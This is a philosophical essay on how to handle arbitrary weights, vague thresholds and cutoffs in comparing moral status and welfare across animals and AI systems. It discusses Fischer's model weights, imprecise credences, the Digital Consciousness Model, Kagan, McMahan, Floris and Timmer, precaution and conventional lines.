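Vasco Grilo raised the problem of arbitrary weights in a comment on the post where St. Jules set out his model of many standards for welfare. Grilo was criticizing a book by Bob Fischer on comparing welfare across species. The book combines three models of an animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have per unit of time. It gives 30 per cent credence to a neurophysiological model, 10 per cent to an equality model and 60 per cent to a simple additive model. Grilo found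 only one line about these weights in the book.

The equality model's arbitrary 10 per cent weight matters most for animals with low welfare ranges on the other two models. If the equality model gives every animal the same welfare range as a human, as its name suggests, it adds 0.1 to every animal's average. Suppose the other two models both give an insect a welfare range of 0.001. Its average is then about 0.101, and reducing the equality model's weight from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower this to about 0.011. For an animal at 0.5 on the other two models, the same change would only lower the average from 0.55 to 0.505.

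Grilo thinks people tend to give every model a weight not much below an equal share, even when they know very little, and that this can lead to big mistakes. He imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60 per cent choose the 2nd power, which is correct, and 20 per cent choose each of the others, the weighted average is a power of about 45. Even if the two wrong answers got only 3.3 per cent each, the average would be about 9. Grilo concludes that the answers show only that the children don't know.

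St. Jules replied that the problem may be even worse for moral weights. Physicists can measure gravity, but there may be no way to gather evidence about how to weigh standards of welfare, and perhaps no fact of the matter. He thought arguments could put some limits on the weights. For example, it would be odd if moral weight rose and fell in a jagged way as neuron counts increased. But he suspected this constraint is based more on aesthetics or simplicity than on evidence, and that the choices within such limits are very subjective.

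Grilo proposes replacing each fixed weight with a distribution over possible weights, because using a single constant implies more knowledge than anyone has. He thinks that probability densities should be precise at a fundamental level, which makes expected values precise too. If two densities seem exactly equally plausible, he would average them. St. Jules asked how anyone could choose the form and parameters of these distributions without again being arbitrary. Grilo agreed that the distributions would be arbitrary to some extent.

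There is also more than one way to average distributions. Suppose a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.7 and another from 0.3 to 1 seem equally plausible. Averaging their densities gives being 200 a weight of 0.14. Averaging their endpoints gives a uniform distribution from 0.15 to 0.85, on which being 200 has a weight of 0.07. Grilo's rule supports averaging the densities, which is natural if one of the two distributions is correct. But if there is no fact about which is correct, averaging the endpoints is just as reasonable. When densities are averaged, the distribution that gives a being the higher weight also contributes more to the average. The two neuron scales give a chicken an average weight of about 0.35, nearly all of which comes from the logarithmic scale.

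Grilo and St. Jules differ less in practice than in theory. Grilo tests different expected values when a distribution is very arbitrary, and he suspects that more research would often be worth more than acting on the current best option. St. Jules accepts that people must eventually make some arbitrary choices, though he thinks some are more arbitrary than others. They disagree mainly about what to conclude when the tests give conflicting results. Grilo thinks there is still a precise expected value, while St. Jules is open to saying there isn't one.

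### Using a set of distributions

Someone who finds every exact curve unjustified could instead keep a set of all the distributions she finds acceptable, so that a being's weight becomes a range. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences. Suppose she accepts every uniform distribution that starts between 0 and 0.3 and ends between 0.7 and 1. Being 400's weight then ranges from 0.14 (if the cutoffs run from 0.3 to 1) to 0.57 (if they run from 0 to 0.7).

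She also needs a new decision rule, because there is no single average to maximise. A common rule, called maximality, permits an option unless some alternative is better on every distribution in the set. Suppose she can give a benefit of size 1 to being 400 or a smaller benefit to a human. If the human's benefit is below 0.14, she must help being 400, and if it is above 0.57, she must help the human. Between these values, she may help either.

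This fits hard choices like Chang's two charities better than an exact distribution does, because a tiny improvement to one option needn't decide the choice. If the human's benefit is 0.4, maximality leaves the choice open, and it still does if the benefit rises to 0.41.

But the set also needs boundaries. If the person accepts distributions that start as high as 0.31 instead of 0.3, the lowest weight for being 400 falls from 0.143 to 0.130. If the human's benefit is 0.135, she then no longer has a duty to help being 400, only permission. St. Jules concedes that deciding which distributions to include is a problem for imprecise credences. Defenders can answer that a set still requires fewer unjustified choices than a single curve, even if its boundaries are vague. That is plausible, since someone who can't choose between 0.2 and 0.3 as the starting point can include both.

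The larger problem is that many options can't be ranked. St. Jules gives the example of nematodes. Suppose someone's credence in standards that nematodes fail could be anywhere from some number up to 100 per cent, and the relative importance of those standards is also unsettled. A nematode's weight relative to a human's could then be anywhere from 0 to 1. Because this range includes 0, no number of nematodes definitely outweighs one human, and because it includes values near 1, one human doesn't definitely outweigh two nematodes. Any choice between helping some humans and helping a larger number of nematodes would therefore have no definite answer. St. Jules thinks that in practice this would include every choice between helping humans and helping nematodes.

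Options that can't be ranked also cause problems across a series of choices. Suppose the person plans to give a human a benefit of 0.41. She then gets an offer to help being 400 instead and accepts, which maximality permits. A second offer lets her switch back to the human, but with a benefit of 0.4, and maximality permits her to accept this too. The human ends up 0.01 worse off than under the original plan, and nobody is better off. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing any swap that would leave her with a plan worse on every distribution than an earlier one. Her choice about the last offer would then depend on her earlier plans as well as her current options.

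Where maximality leaves a case open, other moral considerations can settle it, such as a promise to the human or responsibility for the animal's situation. This is an advantage for people who think moral weight is only one of the things that matter. It is less helpful to a charity that has to publish a ranking of its programmes.

### What the Digital Consciousness Model shows about arbitrary weights

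Published models show how much arbitrary weights matter in practice. The most detailed test is in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by Rethink Priorities. The model estimates how strongly the evidence supports consciousness in different systems. It uses 13 "stances", which include scientific theories of consciousness and more informal views, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each stance specifies how strongly each of 20 broad features, such as attention and self-modelling, supports consciousness. The evidence for these features comes from 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules and whether it represents itself.

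Shiller and colleagues applied the model to humans, chickens, large language models from 2024, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They surveyed 16 experts about the language models' indicators, though only 6 answered every question. They surveyed 2 experts about the chickens' indicators and supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves. They gave every system a starting probability of one sixth and updated it on the evidence separately for each stance. They then averaged the results across stances, once with equal weights and once with weights based on plausibility ratings from 13 experts on consciousness.

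| System | Median probability, equal weights | Median probability, expert weights | Lowest and highest stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | at most 0.03 |

Using the experts' weights instead of equal weights barely changes the results, because the experts disagreed so much that their average ratings came out fairly similar. After rescaling, the least plausible stance gets about 3 per cent of the weight and the most plausible about 11 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent under equal weights. Individual experts' ratings would have changed the weights far more. On a scale from 0 to 10, three experts gave 9 to the stance based on similarity to living organisms, and two gave it 0. One expert's ratings would give this stance a quarter of the total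 weight. The language models come out at 0.02 under this stance and 0.57 under the one based on cognitive complexity, so a reader who trusts one expert could get a very different result from a reader who trusts another.

The starting probability matters even more. With a starting probability of a half, the result for humans rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Shiller and colleagues calculate that the evidence about chickens is about 4.6 times as likely if chickens are conscious as if they aren't. Starting probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent then give chickens roughly a 34, 82 and 98 per cent chance of being conscious. For the language models, the ratio is 0.43 and the chances are roughly 5, 30 and 79 per cent. The researchers therefore don't endorse the probabilities in the table. They are more confident about whether the evidence raises or lowers each system's probability, and about the order of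 the four systems. Neither generally depends on the starting probability, as long as it is the same for every system.

They also tested the numbers they had assigned to verbal labels for the strength of evidence, such as "moderate" and "overwhelming". When they merged nine levels of strength into five and reran 11 of the stances, the systems stayed in a similar order, but some of the probabilities changed a lot. On global workspace theory, which connects consciousness with making information widely available within a system, the probability for humans fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4.

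Chickens score higher than the language models on 11 of the 13 stances, but lower on the two that focus on cognitive complexity and on resemblance to a person. Giving those two stances nearly all the weight would reverse even the ranking. The choice of stances is also open to dispute. Shiller and colleagues left out panpsychism, for example, and decided against a catch-all for undiscovered theories because they didn't know what probability to give it or what it would predict. Floris and Timmer similarly object to theories that base moral status on a list of all-or-nothing properties, because adding or removing one item needs as much justification as moving a cutoff by one degree.

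Fischer's weights and those in the Digital Consciousness Model apply to theories, not to cutoffs on one scale, so the results don't transfer directly to cutoffs. A being that meets a high cutoff also meets every lower one. Theories of consciousness aren't ordered this way, so a chicken can do better than a language model on one theory and worse on another. Evidence can also count for or against a theory. Shiller and colleagues note that there may be reason to doubt a theory that gives humans a low probability of consciousness. But cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.5 both classify humans correctly, and no observation would distinguish them.

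The model nevertheless contains cutoffs. It treats each feature as present or absent, and a feature that comes in degrees counts as present if it is present to a sufficient degree. The researchers set requirements between strict and lenient, and they say that readers who consider the results for chickens too low may prefer more lenient requirements. A distribution over cutoffs could replace this single choice. The researchers also suggest that people who think consciousness is vague might read the final number as a degree of determinacy, or as the expected amount of a quality that comes in degrees. The model gives the same number on every reading, even though the right decision may depend on which reading is used.

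### A procedure for checking which decisions survive

A donor can apply the same caution to cutoffs by trusting only conclusions that hold across many reasonable distributions. She should begin with a particular decision, because a distribution can be too arbitrary to give a chicken an exact weight but good enough to show that ten chickens matter more than one human. She should then fix the unit of value, because if she changed it along with the distribution, she wouldn't know which had changed the result. St. Jules (2024), in *Sequence overview*, recommends using human welfare as the unit and expects this to increase the priority of nonhumans.

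Next, she varies the scale, the range and the shape. Suppose again that a unit of money can give the same benefit to 1 human, 10 chickens with a capacity of 0.4, or 1,000 shrimps with a capacity of 0.1. The table shows the average value of each use under six distributions. Helping the human is always worth 1.

| Distribution of cutoffs | Chickens | Shrimps | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 4 | 100 | Shrimps |
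| Even over the square root of capacity, from 0 to 1 | 6.3 | 316 | Shrimps |
| Even over the square of capacity, from 0 to 1 | 1.6 | 10 | Shrimps |
| Uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.3 | 0 | Chickens |
| Peaked at 0.5, from 0 to 1 | 3.2 | 20 | Shrimps |
| Bell curve, centre 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.03 | Chickens |

Helping chickens is better than helping humans under all six distributions, although its value varies by a factor of four. Helping shrimps is best under four of them and worst under the other two. The donor can therefore be fairly confident in preferring chickens to humans and much less confident in preferring shrimps to chickens.

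She also needs to change several features at once, because two changes can reverse the ranking together even if neither does so alone. If she spreads the cutoffs evenly over the square of capacity, chickens are worth 1.6. If she keeps the original scale and starts the range at 0.3, they are worth 1.4. Chickens outweigh humans in both cases. If she makes both changes, chickens are worth only 0.77 and humans outweigh them.

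The choice of which distributions to test is arbitrary too, and she could make any preference for chickens fail by including a distribution that starts at 0.4. Clear cases rule out some distributions, such as any that exclude ordinary adult humans. For the rest, she can report the point at which each decision changes, so readers can judge whether it is reasonable. With a uniform distribution that ends at 1, chickens take priority over humans as long as the distribution starts below one third. With a bell curve centred on 0.5, they do so as long as the standard deviation is above about 0.08. Shrimps take priority over chickens whenever the share of cutoffs at or below 0.1 is more than a hundredth of the share at or below 0.4.

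This last result narrows the dispute from the whole curve to whether a being at 0.1 clearly lacks moral status. If it clearly lacks status, no cutoffs belong below 0.1 and the money should go to chickens. If it is a borderline case, placing even a small share of the cutoffs below 0.1 is enough to favour the shrimps. Research could still change the decision by showing that shrimps are more sentient than the donor assumed. If their capacity were 0.3 instead of 0.1, they would be worth 167 even on the uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.8.

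## Other ways to handle a vague threshold

Four of the six distributions the donor tested favoured shrimps and the other two favoured chickens, so she might ask whether she needs a distribution at all. Philosophers have also suggested dropping the cutoff, adding a middle category, reducing the jump at the threshold, being cautious, and setting the cutoff by agreement.

### Giving some standing to any degree of a capacity

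Kagan's remedy is to have no cutoff. In his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he argues that a being with any autonomy has some rights, and that these rights get stronger as its autonomy increases. Floris and Timmer call this the any-degree view. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book, Kagan bases his approach on the ideas that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, and that beings with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it.

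Giving animals weaker rights helps with cases that are difficult for theories on which all animals have the same rights as people. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, describes Kagan's example of a castaway who must kill an animal, such as a fish, to survive. The castaway would have to let himself die if the fish had the same right to life as a person, but his need to survive can override a much weaker right.

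If status rises in proportion to the capacity, Kagan's view gives every being the same weight as averaging over a uniform distribution. But Kagan doesn't need probabilities for a cutoff that he thinks doesn't exist, so he avoids the dispute about what those probabilities mean. He still has to decide how quickly status rises, and a theorist who can't choose between two distributions will find it just as hard to choose between a weight of c and a weight of c².

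Floris and Timmer object that whether a being has any autonomy at all also depends on abilities that come in degrees. Autonomy requires a being to have preferences, choose among them and set ends. Choosing requires it to collect, understand and remember information, and it can do all of these more or less well. Some level of these abilities must be just enough for the smallest degree of autonomy, and a slightly lower level must fall short.

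A defender can reply that this is a question for science, like the temperature at which water freezes. It also seems reasonable to respect only the choices of beings that can make them, since a being that falls just short has none to respect. Floris and Timmer accept the point about respecting choices but reject the comparison with freezing, because there is no equally clear account of minimal autonomy. Scientists can find out which animals meet a given definition of it, but not which definition is right.

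How much this objection matters depends on how status begins. If status rises from zero, a being just above the starting point has almost none, so a small mistake about where that point lies does it almost no harm. The objection is much stronger if every being with any autonomy has equal status. Richard Arneson imagines a being that sets itself an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is "lunch, now". On the equal-status view, this being has the same status as an adult human.

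Equal status is more attractive when the capacity is sentience. Kagan uses "unitarianism" for the view that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A unitarian can say that a barely sentient being has full status but very little at stake, so a mistake about whether it feels anything also does little harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns against inferring status from the strength of our reasons to help. Singer and McMahan think death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals, which would be a reason to save the human first even if the human and the animal had equal status. But this reply only works for interests that shrink as sentience fades. If every being with full status has the same right not to be killed, that right still appears suddenly at the lowest degree of sentience.

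### Dividing animals into a few levels

If status keeps rising with capacity, some ordinary adults have higher status than others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He isn't very worried about it, because the differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For readers who are worried, he offers a solution he calls practical realism. On this approach, we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual limits on knowledge and motivation. Agents like us would make too many mistakes with a hundred levels of status, so Kagan expects the best rules to have about six.

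As an illustration, he puts persons at the top, followed by animals such as dolphins, great apes and squid. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits and cows, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects and spiders. People would normally assign an animal to a level by its species or a broader biological group, because most people would underestimate animals if they judged each one's mind themselves. They would make exceptions for obvious cases, such as a golden retriever that began writing poetry after taking a miraculous vitamin. All normal adults would share a level and so have equal status.

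These levels are easier to use than a distribution, which requires an estimate of each animal's exact capacity. But they bring back thresholds, as Floris and Timmer point out. Elmore describes the result as a step function, flat within each level and rising at each boundary. Kagan can at least give a practical reason for putting a boundary where people can recognise it. Real species also aren't spread evenly like the row of 1,001 beings, so a boundary in a wide gap between two groups might not affect any actual animal, though this defence fails wherever the animals near a boundary are very similar.

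The values of the levels are also in doubt. Elmore reports Jeff Sebo's criticism that Kagan relies on intuitions about simple cases, which may be biased because people tend to underestimate animals' capacities and may resist the changes that taking animals seriously would require. Elmore replies that people can overcome such biases through careful reflection. The same criticism and reply apply to choosing a distribution because its weights feel right.

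### McMahan's middle tier

McMahan's theory was originally about killing. Below a "threshold of respect", the wrongness of killing a being depends on the strength of its interest in continuing to live. Above the threshold, all wrongful killings of innocent beings are equally wrong, even if one victim loses seventy years of life and another loses two. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan lists seven challenges to this theory and considers all of them powerful. One is that every adult began life below the threshold and developed gradually, so it is hard to believe that they became everyone else's equal at a particular moment. Another is that a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees.

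He suggests a refinement with two thresholds. Beings below the lower one are conscious but clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy, and people may trade their interests against one another according to their strength. Beings above the upper one clearly have all three capacities, and nobody may intentionally sacrifice the innocent among them except to prevent a vastly greater harm to others above that threshold. Beings between the thresholds have higher capacities that are still developing or have stopped partway.

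In his earlier book, *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan gave "intermediate moral status" to beings in the unclear zone. Floris and Timmer stress that this is a claim about the status these beings have, not a policy of treating them as if they had full status. The claim therefore answers the complaint that a theory should change when nobody can justify its threshold.

Timmer observes that degrees of moral status can differ in the strength of the reasons to protect a being's rights and interests, or in which rights and interests count. A middle tier could, for instance, forbid killing a being for food but allow killing it to save a person's life. No fixed moral weight can do this if benefits add up, because the pleasure of enough diners would outweigh the being's life.

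Ebert argues that intermediate status does not solve the problem of the arbitrary line. Suppose beings below 0.3 count for nothing, beings from 0.3 to 0.7 count for half, and beings above 0.7 count fully. This replaces one jump of 1 with two jumps of 0.5, and the theorist must decide where to put each one. With a hundred equal jumps, each would be only 0.01, so a theorist who keeps adding tiers to shrink the jumps will end up with graded status.

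The middle tier may also be very broad. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan explores whether most animals have an intermediate status that makes their suffering matter less than that of persons. A single tier that covered most animals would treat a parrot and a lizard alike and leave most of the interesting comparisons unsettled.

### Keeping the threshold but limiting the jump

Floris and Timmer think theories of moral status need thresholds and can't avoid placing them arbitrarily. Their solution, the moderate discontinuity view, limits how much crossing a threshold can change a being's status. Beings close to the threshold but on opposite sides of it may differ only moderately in status, and any large difference must come mainly from how far the beings are from the threshold.

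They illustrate this with a capacity measured from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. On the kind of view they reject, a being at 4 has a status of 4 and a being at 6 has a status of 10. They argue that such a large difference between these two beings is arbitrary because the choice of 5 is arbitrary. The being at 6 might reasonably count for somewhat more than the being at 4, and a being at 10 could count for far more than one at 1.

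In one version of the view, status keeps rising above the threshold. In a second, it makes a moderate jump at the threshold and then stays level. In a third, it rises to the threshold and levels off there without a jump. A distribution with cutoffs spread evenly from 0 to 5 gives the same pattern of weights as the third version. Floris and Timmer don't need to explain what the probabilities represent, but they do need to choose where status levels off and how large a jump counts as moderate. They also admit that there is another arbitrary threshold at the bottom, where a being first has the capacity, and they say the jump there should be moderate too.

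An epistemicist could deny that if a threshold's location is arbitrary, the jump there must be small. If there is a hidden line, a large change could occur there even though we don't know where it is. Floris and Timmer's argument is stronger if there is no hidden line, because then nothing explains why a large difference should occur at one point rather than another.

### Equality among persons and superiority over animals

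Many philosophers believe both that all persons have equal status and that persons have far higher status than other animals. Floris and Timmer argue that these beliefs conflict. Suppose a dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child is at 6 and an adult is at 10, with the threshold still at 5. Because the child and the dolphin are close together, the child can have only moderately higher status than the dolphin. If the adult and the child are equals, the same is true of the adult. If the adult instead has far higher status than the dolphin because of the greater distance between them, the adult must also have much higher status than the child.

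Since hardly anyone will give up equality among persons, Floris and Timmer conclude that we must reject great superiority. They think it follows that modest medical improvements or entertainment can't justify harming dolphins or apes, and that preserving these animals' habitats can sometimes matter more than expanding farms or tourism.

The argument is strongest for animals near the threshold. Suppose a being's status equals its degree of the capacity if that degree is below 5, and is 6 if the degree is 5 or higher. A dolphin at 4 then has two thirds of a person's status, but a mouse at 1 has only one sixth. Someone could accept the argument about dolphins and apes and still think persons have far higher status than mice.

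Christiano (2014) offers a possible reply. He considers how persons can be equals if some are more rational than others, and ends with a dilemma. We can either accept that persons are equal in one respect and unequal in another, or treat differences in rationality above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which may call for redistribution but don't affect status.

The first option lets a defender of superiority say that adults and children have an equal right not to be killed, while adults have higher status in some other respect, such as their right to run their own lives. These beliefs don't contradict each other because they concern different protections. But Floris and Timmer can repeat their argument for each protection. If the child has a very strong right not to be killed and the dolphin has a weak one, a small difference in capacity still makes a large difference in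 how others may treat them. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, claims to explain why differences between persons don't matter. The comparison with talent may explain this too, but it doesn't explain why the difference between the dolphin and the child matters so much.

Ebert would avoid the threshold by grounding equality in a property that doesn't come in degrees. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning the capacity to have any experience. Dolphins and mice presumably have this capacity, so the proposal would preserve equality among persons and also extend it to many animals. The proposal also depends on consciousness having no borderline cases, which Schwitzgebel denies.

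Using a distribution over cutoffs doesn't remove the conflict. It would give the child full weight and the dolphin very little only if almost all the cutoffs lay between 4 and 6. The exact position of such a narrow band would be nearly as hard to defend as a single cutoff.

### Precaution and expected value

People can also decide how to treat an unclear case without settling its status. Sebo and Long describe two ways to do this in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, citing earlier work by Sebo and by Birch. Suppose one particle collider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a black hole that destroys the planet, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. On one interpretation of the precautionary principle, people should assume in both cases that the disaster will happen and ask whether the benefits outweigh it. On the expected-value principle, they should multiply the harm by its probability,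 so the second collider's risk counts ten times as much.

For someone with a distribution over cutoffs, the expected-value principle is the same as averaging, so precaution is the only real alternative. A cautious person treats being 400 as though it had moral status if she considers it a borderline case. She doesn't need a distribution, and she can agree with people who would have chosen very different ones, as long as they all consider the case borderline. Precaution also suits choices in which protecting the being requires little sacrifice and harming it could be a grave wrong.

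Precaution works less well when protection is expensive or someone else needs help. If she can save either being 400 or an adult human from the same injury, but not both, precaution gives her no reason to prefer the human. Birch makes a similar complaint about treating indeterminate animals exactly like clear cases. Protection also changes suddenly at the edge of the unclear region. If that region starts at 0.3, being 299 gets no protection and being 300 gets full protection.

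Sebo and Long try to use a weaker principle that supporters of both approaches can accept. They argue that people have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They compare this with drunk driving, which is usually wrong even if the chance of an accident is small. They then argue that by 2030 some AI systems will have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, so people will have a duty to consider those systems' interests.

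The word "non-negligible" introduces another cutoff. Sebo and Long set it at 1 in 1,000 to be generous to sceptics, though they think the right figure is much lower. According to a survey by Monton that they cite, philosophers generally put it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion. On Sebo and Long's working figure, the duty covers an AI system with a 0.11 per cent chance of being conscious but not one with a 0.09 per cent chance.

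How much this matters depends on what happens above the cutoff. If people multiply a system's moral weight by the probability that it is conscious, a system that just qualifies gets about a thousandth of the weight it would have if it were certainly conscious. A mistake about one system is then minor, but such mistakes add up across a billion systems. If people use precaution, even a single system goes from no weight to full weight when it crosses the cutoff. Sebo and Long also describe a view with no cutoff, which counts every risk, however small. Combined with expected value, it can lead to fanaticism, as with the donor who spent everything on microscopic worms.

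The uncertainty in the AI case is also mostly about whether a system is conscious, not about a vague threshold. The rule covers being 400 only if people treat the share of cutoffs that being 400 meets as if it were a probability.

### Drawing a line by agreement

A society could also choose a cutoff the way it chooses a voting age. The best argument for this is that institutions need rules that people can follow and check. A reviewer of Floris and Timmer's article suggested that the vague region might not be arbitrary. On this view, the only arbitrary decision is how to treat beings within the region, and a society can make that decision for practical reasons.

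The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related argument for a criterion that is simple, stable and hard to misinterpret, such as treating every human as having full moral status. If people could set the required capacity themselves, some would set it too high and mistreat vulnerable humans, such as drug convicts, who meet the true standard. A distribution over cutoffs seems especially open to this abuse, because an official could lower someone's moral weight by changing either the estimate of their capacity or the shape of the distribution.

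Floris and Timmer reply that conventions rest on arbitrary decisions and could support views that discriminate against disabled people, people of certain ages or other species. The comparison with voting is also weak because a 17-year-old who can't vote this year will be able to next year, and meanwhile she can complain and has many other protections. An animal below a conventional line for moral status may stay there all its life, with no way to object. And as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, treating a being as if it had moral status to prevent bad effects on others isn't the same as acting for that being's sake.

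A conventional line makes more sense as a legal rule whose position depends on a moral theory. Suppose a practice causes each animal a harm of size 1 and gives humans a benefit of size 0.3 per animal. If the distribution over cutoffs is uniform from 0 to 1, legislators should ban the practice for species above 0.3. A larger benefit would justify a higher line, so the law could draw different lines for different practices without implying that moral status starts at any of them.

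### Comparing the methods on one being

Suppose an agent can spare being 400 an injury or spare an adult human an injury that is 0.45 times as bad. The table compares what each method recommends under invented settings. The distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, and the borderline cases run from 0.3 to 0.7. The five levels are each 0.2 wide and have values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The middle tier counts for half. On the moderate discontinuity view, status rises in proportion to the capacity up to 0.5, jumps by a fifth and then stays level. The conventional line is at 0.5.

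| Method | Weight of being 400 relative to a human | Whom to help | Largest sudden change in weight | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over cutoffs | 0.4 | Human | None | The distribution |
| Any degree, rising in proportion | 0.4 | Human | None | How quickly status rises |
| Five levels | 0.5 | Being 400 | 0.3 | The boundaries and values of the levels |
| Middle tier | 0.5 | Being 400 | 0.5 | Two thresholds and the middle value |
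| Moderate discontinuity | 0.67 | Being 400 | 0.17 | The threshold and the size of the jump |
| Precaution | Treated as 1 | Being 400 | 1 | The lower edge of the unclear region |
| Expected value, ignoring chances below 0.001 | 0.4 | Human | 0.001 | The distribution and the smallest chance that counts |
| Conventional line | 0 | Human | 1 | The position of the line |

Several of these results depend more on the settings than on the methods. If the middle tier counted for 0.4 instead of 0.5, its supporters would help the human. If the conventional line were at 0.4, its supporters would help being 400. With five levels, being 399 would have a weight of only 0.3, so the agent would help the human instead.

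The result also depends on how bad the human's injury is. If it were 0.35 times as bad as the injury to being 400, every method except the conventional line would favour being 400. If it were 0.7 times as bad, only precaution would.

Precaution and conventional lines require the fewest choices because each needs only one number, but a small change to that number can switch a being between full weight and none. Averaging and graded status require a whole curve. A donor dividing a budget between fish and people can use that curve, but an inspector deciding whether a slaughter regulation covers squid needs a yes or a no.
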